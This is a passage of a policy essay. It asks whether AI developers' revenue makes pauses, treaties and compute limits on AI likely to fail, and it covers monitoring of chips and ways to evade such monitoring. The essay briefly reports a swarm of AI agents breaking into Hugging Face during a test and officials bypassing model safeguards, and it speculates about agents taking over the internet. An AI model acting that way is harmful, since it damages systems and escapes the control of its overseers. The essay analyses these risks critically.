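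### What a better dataset would contain

A better study would start from proposals instead of outcomes. Researchers could collect every serious attempt to restrain a technology in a few countries over a fixed period, using bills, petitions, scientists' open letters and draft treaties. This would include proposals that failed immediately and those that succeeded quietly and were forgotten.

For each proposal, they would record what people expected at the time. Company filings and analysts' forecasts could supply the expected date of the first sales, the size of the market and the share the largest firms hoped to keep. Opinion polls from before each ban could measure stigma. Different researchers who had not seen the revenue figures should score the outcomes.

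They could then estimate the chance that restraint fails in each year, given that it has lasted until then. A common model for this is

$$h_i(t) = h_0(t)\,e^{\,aT_i + bV_i + cK_i + dS_i}$$

*h* is the failure rate of restraint *i* after *t* years, and *h*<sub>0</sub> is the rate when all the other terms are zero. *T* is the expected time to revenue when someone proposed the restraint, *V* is the size of the market, *K* is the share that sellers could capture, and *S* is the quality of the best substitute. If the weak form is right, *a* should be negative, because a longer wait for revenue would make failure less likely. A ban still in force counts as one that has not failed yet, which avoids the flaw in Kelly's chart.

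Even this would show only a correlation, since dangerous technologies may take longer to reach the market. The most convincing evidence would come from events that changed when the first sales were expected without changing the danger, such as a rival's patent blocking a product or a sudden fall in the price of a component. If governments then became more or less willing to restrain the technology, the change in the timing of revenue would be the most likely reason.

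## AI: revenue and attempts at restraint since 2023

Developers were already selling AI models when the first prominent call to stop training larger ones appeared in March 2023, so the time to commercial revenue was zero, as it was for CFCs and encryption. Revenue from the models has since grown more than a hundredfold while people kept trying to restrain the technology, so AI shows how such attempts fare as the money at stake increases. The models also became more dangerous over the same years, which makes the effects of money and danger hard to separate.

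### How quickly AI earns money

Developers seldom publish when a model finished training. OpenAI did for GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022. The company spent about seven months testing and adjusting the model, then began selling it to subscribers on 14 March 2023. By comparison, bacterial insulin was approved for sale four years after Genentech announced it. An AI model needs no new factory and usually no regulator's permission, so sales can begin on the day of release.

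Anthropic's revenue rose from $787 million in the second quarter of 2025 to $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to documents described by Fortune (2026). *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports later figures from the company's filing for a stock market listing. Revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17 billion in the third, up from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025.

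OpenAI's revenue figures come from *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026), and its loss figure comes from *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026).

| July–September 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth since the previous quarter | 47% | Nearly 50% |
| Multiple of revenue a year earlier | 12 | Almost 3 |
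| Operating loss | $0.57 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Valuation sought from investors | $1.4 trillion | $1.25 trillion |

AI revenue forecasts are unreliable even over a month. According to Landymore, OpenAI put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion in October 2026, $20 billion less than it had told investors in September.

### Losses and commitments

A company that loses money on its sales might seem to have less to defend than a profitable one. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter but returned to a loss in the third, which it blamed mainly on computing capacity bought under short-term contracts. Such capacity costs much more than capacity bought years ahead. OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned.

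Both companies can carry on because investors expect much larger sales later. At a discount rate of 15%, a valuation of $1.4 trillion makes sense only if Anthropic will earn the equivalent of $210 billion a year in profit indefinitely. Even at 10%, it would need $140 billion a year. Its revenue, at the third-quarter rate, is $68 billion a year. Most of the company's value would therefore come from income that doesn't exist yet, much of it from models that nobody has trained. A halt on new models could wipe out a large part of that value even if Anthropic kept all its current customers.

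Spending commitments add to the pressure. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. It must spend $70 billion of that within twelve months, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). If sales stopped growing, those payments would use up a year's revenue before the company paid any staff. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, so it could survive a short halt, but it might not survive a long one. It could try to resell its computing capacity, but if the halt also bound its rivals, they would be selling too. The builders, chip makers and electricity companies that expect to receive the money would also have reason to oppose a halt, although they sell no AI.

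Losses can give developers a reason to support a halt to training if it binds everyone, because they could keep selling their existing models while saving much of the cost of training new ones. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, a 2026 blog post, makes this point about Anthropic, calling it "pretty convenient" if competitors stop while a company keeps earning billions. A developer with a popular model may therefore support a general pause on training but oppose a pause that applies only to itself, or any ban on sales.

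OpenAI has already set aside one of its reservations because it needed money. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, once called advertising in a chatbot "unsettling" and a last resort. The company introduced advertisements in February 2026, and by August they were on course to bring in $1 billion a year. Few people would call advertising a catastrophic risk, so this is at most a small example of a company abandoning restraint.

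### The pause letter and the promises to pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked every laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed it. None of the leading developers agreed to the pause, and no government ordered one.

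Reuters had reported three months earlier that OpenAI expected revenue of $200 million in 2023 and $1 billion in 2024. By the third quarter of 2026, its annualized revenue was 200 times its 2023 forecast. The letter therefore failed while the industry's income was still small, though Microsoft had already promised OpenAI billions of dollars in the hope of earning more.

Amodei, whose company released its first Claude model in the same month as the letter, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause made little sense in 2023 for a reason unrelated to money. He says researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time, because the models were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, and studying them would have revealed little about how to control stronger ones. This is a fair objection to a six-month pause, but it doesn't address the letter's other purpose,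 to give governments time to write rules before they needed them.

Some developers promised to stop under certain conditions. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that committed it to pause if its models became too capable for it to keep safe. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds that each company would set for itself.

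These promises weakened as the companies grew. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework to say it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause with safety goals it would publish and grade itself against, according to *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical commentary. The commentary adds that investors valued the company at around $4 billion when it made the promise. By early 2026, Anthropic was earning more than that every quarter.

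The timing fits the weak form of the claim, but Anthropic offers another explanation, that a pause by one company would mostly give the lead to whoever kept going, as The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports. That was equally true in 2023, when the company made its promise, but it later came closer to having to keep that promise, and doing so would have cost far more. The two explanations are also hard to tell apart, because a company that loses its lead to a rival also loses its customers.

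### Models withheld or switched off in 2026

Anthropic held back a finished product, Claude Mythos, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It restricted the model to members of a consortium called Project Glasswing. In June 2026 the restricted version was still subsidised, according to Research & Development World, so the company was probably not giving up much profit. Computing capacity was also scarce, and machines not running Mythos could serve other paying customers.

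On 9 June Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 12 June the US Commerce Department imposed a stricter limit, ordering the company to cut off all foreign nationals, and Anthropic disabled both models worldwide. Officials had reportedly found ways to bypass the safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). The order gave no specific details of the security concern (Reuters, 2026, *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access*). Anthropic obeyed, though it called the order disproportionate (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*).

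The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic earned an average of $127 million a day that quarter, so losing every sale for the 18 days would have cost it about $2.3 billion. Its actual loss must have been much smaller, since customers could still pay for its older models, and its revenue more than doubled that quarter.

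This kind of law failed to contain encryption in the 1990s. It worked better here because Anthropic's customers use its models over the internet and never receive a copy, so the company could withdraw Fable 5 from everyone at once. Nobody could withdraw PGP once people had copies, and an export order would likewise do much less against a model that people had already downloaded.

Anthropic also refused to let the US armed forces use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission to use them for any lawful purpose. In February 2026 President Trump announced an order barring the federal government from using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon designated the company a security risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but that an appeals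 panel upheld the designation in September.

Anthropic's main Pentagon contract, signed in 2025, was worth up to $200 million. That is about 4% of what the company earned in the first quarter of 2026, although the designation could also drive away private customers. But Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026) reports that the dispute contributed to a surge in use that briefly put Claude at the top of the US App Store. The refusal may have cost Anthropic nothing overall. It also did not rule out all military and intelligence work. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions a report that the company had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to help with offensive cyber operations.

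### Chatbots for minors, national suspensions and data centres

Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, banned users under 18 from open-ended chats in November 2025, after families sued it over harm to teenagers, including suicides. Minors made up roughly a tenth of its users. The company expected its revenue to reach a rate of about $50 million a year by the end of 2025, so if minors brought in as much per user as adults, it gave up around $5 million a year. The lawsuits could have cost it more. Teenagers could still use other companies' chatbots.

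In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a mild restraint on companion chatbots and vetoed a stricter one. The law he signed requires the chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind minors regularly that they are talking to a machine. The bill he vetoed would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. Newsom argued that it might amount to a total ban on minors using these products. Technology companies had lobbied against the bill, so the veto may reflect their influence as well as his stated concern.

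Some governments have suspended a chatbot nationally. At the end of March 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. OpenAI restored it after adding privacy notices, a way to object to the use of personal data in training, and an age check. The block was easy to get around. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) found that Italian programmers' output on the website GitHub fell by about half over two working days and then recovered, while more Italians began using tools that disguise a computer's location.

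In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to make sexual images of real women and children. Both governments restored access within about a month, after promises of better safeguards. Like Italy, they wanted a safer product rather than an end to its sale. A seller in that position loses a few weeks of revenue from one country and can resume sales by complying.

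Local councils have stopped some of the data centres that AI depends on. In August 2025 St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium on new ones. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition, found that opponents had blocked US projects worth $18 billion and delayed another $46 billion worth between May 2024 and March 2025. But developers can build elsewhere, and Anthropic alone has since committed to spend about 14 times the combined total. Residents also complain mostly about noise, water and electricity bills, and only sometimes about AI itself, so many of these halts are only partly restraint in the sense used here.

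National politicians, by contrast, have supported expansion. President Trump backed more data centres on the same day he announced an AI safety agreement, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

### The developers ask to slow down

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that AI was writing more than 80% of the code it added to its software. The company warned of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. It said it would support a pause only if several well-resourced laboratories in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI argued that democratic governments should set the rules and that no one company should decide the pace (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa didn't think Anthropic's proposal was "a genuine call to slow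 down" (quoted in Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*).

Amodei went further in September, writing that companies must improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI was speeding up its own development. The other was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over much of the internet.

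His plan had three steps, and Anthropic committed only to the first, which was to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like that of its employees. Limits on the rate of progress would come later, first through coordination among companies in democratic countries and then between governments. He promised that coordination would provide time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers backed his call.

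On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, independent audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord created no binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Axios summarised its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting companies police themselves (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

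Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation that would include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He wrote that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, but said that at other times it doesn't.

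The company's message to investors is in tension with the essays. According to the commentator's earlier reading of the filing, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. If that is right, Anthropic wants the law to limit something its shareholders are paying it to attempt. This isn't necessarily hypocritical, since a company can fear a race and still think it must compete until someone stops everyone, but it does mean that Anthropic's own restraint depends on a law that doesn't exist yet.

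Anthropic's IPO filing warns investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also warns that the company's position on safety could provoke political backlash or disproportionate regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*).

### Politics, lobbying and public opinion

Some employees wanted more restraint than their companies were offering. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

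On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. Such a suit could restrain a company by making it pay for the kind of harm that firms in Acemoglu and Lensman's model ignore, even if it forbids nothing. The court has not yet decided whether OpenAI is liable, so the suit's effect on the company's plans is unknown.

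Trump's position changed over the same months. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 4 October he announced a federal task force on AI, according to the Washington Examiner. In early November he told Reuters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. He had moved towards accepting voluntary precautions but not binding limits. His stated reason was competition with China, which would remain even if AI companies earned nothing.

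AI companies and their investors have also become large political donors. Leading the Future, a group that supports candidates opposed to strict AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, though both sums are very small compared with its revenue.

 

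The AI industry hasn't won every dispute over regulation. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, although some of the largest technology companies had wanted the ban. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill in September 2024 that OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans and be able to shut their models down. A year later he signed a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. AI companies were earning much more in 2025 than in 2024, so on revenue alone one would have expected the law first and the veto second, but the law that passed cost the companies little.

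Most Americans tell pollsters they would accept slower AI progress. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. In a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, 72% of voters preferred slowing AI down and 8% preferred speeding it up. Neither question mentioned giving up a tool people use or some of their pension's growth. The supporters are a large but unorganised group, the kind Olson expected to lose to a few rich companies.

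### Which kinds of restraint held

| Attempt | What it restrained | Revenue at stake | Who decided | Duration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | Training beyond GPT-4 | OpenAI forecast $200 million for 2023 | Developers and governments | Never began | Not adopted |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Models it couldn't make safe | Future income from new models | Anthropic | September 2023 to February 2026 | Collapsed |
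| Limits on military use | Domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons | Contract worth up to $200 million, plus other customers | Anthropic | In dispute since February 2026 | Held |
| Restricted access to Mythos | General sale of one model | Probably little profit | Anthropic | Still in force in June 2026 | Held in that period |
| Export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Access by foreign nationals | At most $2.3 billion | US government | 18 days | Held until lifted |
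| ChatGPT in Italy | Use in one country | A few weeks of Italian sales | Privacy regulator | About four weeks | Held, but some users got around it |
| Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia | Use in two countries | A few weeks of local sales | Governments | Up to a month | Held until lifted |
| Character.AI's age limit | Open-ended chats with minors | Perhaps $5 million a year | Character.AI, under legal pressure | Since November 2025 | Held at one company |
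| Local data centre halts | Construction in one area | Billions of dollars in projects | Local councils | Often a year | Leaked |
| White House accord, 2026 | No limit on training or sales | None directly | Six companies and the president | Since September 2026 | Too early to score |

Nearly everyone in the table was already selling AI, so time to revenue can't explain why some restraint held and some didn't. The share of a company's expected income at risk fits the pattern better. Restraint held when it removed one use, one group of customers or one model for a short time, and the seller could still earn money from everything else. It failed when it might have kept a developer from building its next model while its rivals carried on.

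Who imposed the restraint also mattered. Anthropic was earning more than $100 million a day when it received a government order that it thought disproportionate, and it soon switched off its newest models. Yet it abandoned its own promise to pause without being forced to. A company with large revenue can evidently still obey the law, but that revenue may make laws restraining it harder to pass. No government has yet ordered a general halt to training more capable models, so nobody knows whether AI's revenue would cause one to fail.

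The weak form also wouldn't predict that AI leaders would become more open to slowing down as revenue grew. They mostly ignored the request to pause in 2023, when the industry earned little, but several asked for a slower pace in 2026, when they had far more to lose. Frightening incidents and stronger models probably explain the change, and the leading companies might lose little from a slowdown that bound every rival. So far they have accepted evaluators and audits, which let them keep selling and training, but none has agreed to a binding limit on speed.

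## What the historical evidence implies for AI

A pessimist could infer from this history that attempts to restrain AI will probably fail, because AI has most of the features that went with failed restraint in the earlier cases. Developers can sell a model within months of training it, and the revenue is large and goes mostly to a few companies. Software is easy to copy, as governments learned from encryption, and no other technology can fully substitute for what a general AI system might do. Armed forces and intelligence agencies also want AI, so restraint could fail even if the companies lost interest.

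A long wait for revenue would do little to restrain AI development, because the possible market is so large. In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building AGI, Aguirre (2025) describes the prize as a significant share of the world's $100 trillion annual output, which companies would gain by replacing workers. If one company expected to keep 1% of that output, or $1 trillion a year, starting in ten years, the income would be worth about $1.5 trillion today at a discount rate of 15%. A government that discounted at 4% would value it at nearly $17 trillion.

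In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) asked whether regulation could stop AI from making the world economy grow by 30% a year, about ten times as fast as usual. They expect the incentives to resemble those for nuclear weapons more than those for nuclear power, because AI could bring a military advantage as well as great wealth. Countries have cooperated to limit nuclear weapons, but not well enough to stop them from spreading. A country might also fear holding back alone, because if two equal economies grew at 30% and 3% a year, the first would be about ten times the size of the second after a decade.

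Erdil and Besiroglu use the machines of the Industrial Revolution as a historical parallel. England forbade skilled workers to emigrate and manufacturers to export machinery. Between the 1780s and the 1840s, smugglers frequently got workers, machines and blueprints out anyway, and the government eventually repealed the bans as futile.

England's failure to keep its machines from other countries is good evidence that one country can't easily keep a valuable technology to itself. It is weaker evidence about restraint, because England kept using the machines and only wanted to protect its commercial lead. The countries that received them had no reason to help. If the main AI powers all chose to join a treaty, they would have more reason to stop smugglers, though countries outside it would still want AI chips.

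Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that regulation may delay AI's economic effects but is "unlikely" to prevent explosive growth. They accept that governments could restrict the largest training runs for some time. But better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep reducing the cost of training, and the human brain shows that human-level intelligence doesn't require a data centre, so enforcement might eventually require surveillance of almost everyone. However, they are asking whether regulation could hold growth near its historical rate for several decades. A five-year halt wouldn't do that, but it might still be very valuable.

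### Refusing a technology or buying time

Aguirre argues that societies can decline technologies they are able to build, and cites space weapons, environmentally destructive processes and the bioengineering of humans. He wants governments to refuse AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. They would cap the computation used to train a system and the speed at which it can run, to prevent superintelligence.

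His precedents are not a full answer to the pessimist, because few of them involved sellers with much to lose. He also cites the absence of cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, which armies had little reason to want. In a footnote, he concedes that the record "isn't great" for preventing major powers from developing something they strongly want.

His case therefore depends on persuading investors and governments not to want superintelligence. He thinks it would take power away from whoever built it, so a government that understood this would refuse it out of self-interest. If investors and governments believed him, the expected revenue would tempt them much less, because they wouldn't expect to be able to enjoy it. But believing that the risk is serious is evidently not enough to make developers stop, since the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that AI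 could cause human extinction, and their companies kept building it.

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, values restraint mainly because it gives safety research more time. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the annual risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1%. Even if a safe superintelligence would eliminate both dangers, he thinks another year's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He expects safety research to reduce the risk that much each year for at least a few years, though maybe not for decades.

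He also thinks governments could be reasonably confident of enforcing a halt for only a few years. According to one estimate he cites, the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, if a leading developer paused, a secret project with a tenth of its computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. A pause should slow these efficiency gains, but AI that does its own research could speed them up.

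A short delay would cost developers less than a permanent ban. At a 15% discount rate, postponing all future income by three years removes about 36% of its present value. The moratorium on recombinant DNA was brief, and scientists ended it with new precautions in place, so it is a more encouraging precedent for a short delay than for a ban lasting decades.

Ending an AI pause safely would be harder. Someone would have to decide whether the next model was safe enough to train, and an American developer might have to show its methods to international inspectors. Carlsmith expects the US government to fear that those methods would reach China. He also worries that a body powerful enough to enforce a worldwide halt could abuse its power, and that democracies could lose their lead to authoritarian rivals.

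### Does rivalry make restraint pointless?

Politicians and AI companies often argue that the United States shouldn't adopt safety rules because China would then win the AI race. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), this argument assumes that a lead would last, that rules slow developers enough to matter, and that getting ahead makes a country safer.

Abiri disputes all three. The performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9.3% to 1.7% between January 2024 and February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity. In a trial of US government guidelines on AI risk, 67% of participating companies said the guidelines had streamlined their internal reviews. China also regulates AI, and Baidu had to hold back its chatbot for about six months while regulators assessed it. He also argues that racing without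 safeguards makes every country less safe, partly because it gives more people access to help with biological weapons.

These are good reasons to keep safety rules, but weaker reasons for a halt. Guidelines that make reviews smoother are very different from a ban on training the next model. If a lead lasts only months, racing for it is less rewarding, but a country that paused alone would also fall behind sooner.

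Carlsmith suggests that two countries might both choose to wait. For example, a government might believe that the chance of human extinction is 50% if its own country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither races. Racing may look sensible if the rival is already racing, but if the rival is waiting, racing adds 40 percentage points to the risk. In that case, unlike in the prisoners' dilemma, it may be better to wait too.

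Under these assumptions, the countries mainly need to trust each other to wait. But both governments also have to believe the danger is real. A government that thought the risk was close to zero would go ahead anyway, and the expected revenue would give it another reason to do so.

### Halting training without halting sales

How hard companies fight a halt also depends on what they would have to stop doing. Under the plan Barnett describes, governments would forbid training above a set amount of computation, but companies could keep running and selling the models they already had. Training is also easier to police than running models, because a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

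The table works through who would lose revenue under such a plan, and when.

| Who | First months of a halt | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with popular models | Keep selling them and save on training | Lose the income they expected from new models |
| Developers trying to catch up | Lose the chance to train a competitor | Can sell only older or smaller models |
| Chip makers | Lose orders for new training clusters | Sell mostly replacements and chips for approved uses |
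| Data centre owners and lenders | Keep current customers, but their sites lose value | Recover their costs only if demand for existing models grows enough |
| Business customers | Notice little change | Go without better general models |

A halt would therefore hurt chip makers and developers without a leading model first. It would protect the leading developers from new competitors but remove most of their expected growth.

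A rough calculation shows how much investors could lose if Anthropic's sales stopped growing. Suppose the company kept its current sales of $68 billion a year indefinitely and made a 30% profit on them. At a 15% discount rate, that profit would be worth about $136 billion, or about a tenth of the $1.4 trillion valuation the company was seeking. If customers tripled their use of its existing models, the profit would be worth about 30% of that valuation.

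Time to commercial revenue is therefore a poor guide to how AI developers would react to a halt. It is zero for their existing products, but those products could stay on sale. A halt would threaten income from future models, and developers have reason to defend that income because they expect it to be very large. Current sales matter partly because they pay for the developers' lobbying.

A halt to further training would spare existing sales only while the models on sale were acceptably safe to run. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe itself or give substantial help in developing one that could, or if someone could modify it to do either. Once a developer has trained such a model, governments have to control its use as well as further training. AI already writes most of Anthropic's new code, so some models may be close to this threshold. A halt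 after developers had crossed it would also threaten current revenue, giving companies more reason to resist.

### Why the opportunity may be shrinking

Barnett argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they later wanted to. Most AI computing power is still in a few large data centres, but smuggling and ordinary sales are spreading chips to more countries. A secret project needs only enough chips for one dangerous training run, so being able to find 95% of the world's supply doesn't help inspectors much. Developers are also learning to spread training across many smaller sites, which could let them avoid limits on the size of any one cluster.

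Better algorithms weaken any fixed limit on training computation. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Scher and colleagues, who propose an international agreement to prevent superintelligence, would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations but leave clusters of up to 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, unmonitored. Such a cluster would take about two years to reach the limit. After two years of threefold annual improvement in algorithms, it could train an equally capable model in under three months. After one year of sixtyfold improvement, it could do so in 12 days.

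Barnett judges it almost impossible to reverse algorithmic progress or the creation of a dangerous model, but easier to reverse the companies' political influence. If he is right, AI revenue does more lasting harm to restraint by paying for research than by paying for lobbyists.

Barnett doesn't know where the point of no return lies, and doubts that anyone will recognise it in advance. This is close to Collingridge's dilemma, since governments would have to act before they had clear evidence. He proposes starting with measures that keep a later halt possible. Governments could track chips, require new ones to report their location, and encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips. These steps would cost developers little revenue, though chip makers would lose some direct sales.

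Restraint could become politically easier even as it becomes technically harder. Carlsmith expects that people may become much more willing to restrain AI as it changes their lives and as evidence of its dangers accumulates. AI could also help governments monitor an agreement.

### Could AI follow the CFC route?

The CFC phase-out shows that governments can restrain a profitable industry, which raises the question of whether they could restrain AI the same way. Most parts of the ozone treaty have a rough equivalent in the AI agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted.

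| CFC phase-out | Proposed AI agreement |
|---|---|
| Limits on CFCs that tightened over several years | Ban on training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and inspectors' approval required above 10<sup>22</sup> |
| First cut nearly six years after signing | 120 days to move all large chip clusters to declared sites |
| New refrigerants from the same producers | Existing models, plus exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
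| No trade in CFCs with non-members | A "presumption of denial" for sales of AI chips and chip-making equipment to non-members |
| A fund to help poorer countries switch | Access to monitored chips for members |
| Production reports and air measurements | Inspectors, cameras and checks on power and network use |
| Deadlines that members could bring forward without ratifying a new treaty | Urgent changes by a technical body, lasting 30 days unless the United States and China both approve them |

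The AI chip industry is even more concentrated than the CFC industry was. Scher and colleagues note that Nvidia designs most AI chips, that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine needed to produce them. Governments could therefore restrict the supply of chips by regulating a few companies, although China is building its own supply chain.

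CFC factories had to keep producing to meet demand, so closing them eventually cut off the supply. A developer has to train an AI model only once and can then copy it. Barnett estimates that the files for the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and nobody can yet prove that a developer has deleted every copy. The producers' interests also differ. CFCs brought in about 2% of DuPont's revenue, whereas AI is nearly the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic. Google, which has other large businesses, is more like DuPont.

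Narrower AI could substitute for only part of what developers hope to sell. Aguirre wants developers to build "Tool AI", which would help people in fields such as medicine, science and education without combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He argues companies could still innovate and profit. Carlsmith suspects people would have to give up more than Aguirre hopes.

A hospital that wants help reading scans may be happy with a specialised system. A company that wants to automate whole jobs needs a system much closer to the combination Aguirre would forbid, and sales to such companies could justify the largest investments. By contrast, the refrigerants that replaced CFCs did much the same job as CFCs. DuPont also expected fewer competitors in its new market, while a developer of general AI might lose customers to many specialist firms.

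The AI agreement would also leave much less time to adapt than CFC producers had. Scher and colleagues consider moving chips more gradually, but warn that this could give countries more opportunity to hide them.

Under the proposed agreement, members could keep buying AI chips from one another, but countries that stayed out could not buy from members. Like the trade limits on CFCs, this would give countries a reason to join. It would work well against a country that depended on foreign chips, but poorly against one that could make its own or had stockpiled them before the agreement began.

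Countries could also be far more tempted to stay out of an AI agreement than the ozone treaty, because they might hope for military dominance rather than some extra refrigerator sales. The ozone layer kept recovering despite years of illegal CFC production, but Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence could kill everyone. Their proposed agreement therefore goes beyond trade limits to economic sanctions and, as a last resort, action to disrupt a dangerous project.

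**Compensation.** The US Constitution requires the government to pay owners when it takes their property for public use. Scher and colleagues mention such compensated takings as one way to bring chips together at monitored sites. Most large data centres could stay where they are, in private hands, so the cost of compensation might be manageable.

Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking valuations totaling $2.65 trillion in 2026. Compensating their shareholders for lost growth equal to half of that would cost about 1,900 times the ozone treaty fund's budget for 2027–2029. The fund was also for poorer countries, not for DuPont's shareholders, who could expect to gain from sales of the replacement chemicals. AI investors would have no comparable market unless narrower AI turned out to be very profitable.

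**Monitoring.** A site with 100,000 AI chips is hard to hide because it is large and uses a lot of electricity. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably also find sites with 10,000 chips, but that clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. Scientists traced illegal CFCs by sampling the air hundreds of miles away, but a small hidden cluster gives off nothing that could be detected from that distance.

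Inspectors would also have to know what the chips were doing. Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so limiting those connections is one way to prevent training while letting developers sell the use of finished models. Chips that could enforce such limits securely, without inspectors on site, might take two to five years to develop. Under the draft agreement, if inspectors couldn't rule out forbidden training, the owners would have to switch their chips off. Developers would then lose current sales, so they have a commercial reason to help make monitoring work.

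Innovation helped restrict CFCs by making each new limit cheaper to meet. In AI, better general training methods would make limits easier to evade, so Scher and colleagues propose restricting research on them. They estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough for governments to interview and keep track of. But a secret research team is harder to find than a chemical factory, and AI that could do the research would make watching human experts much less useful.
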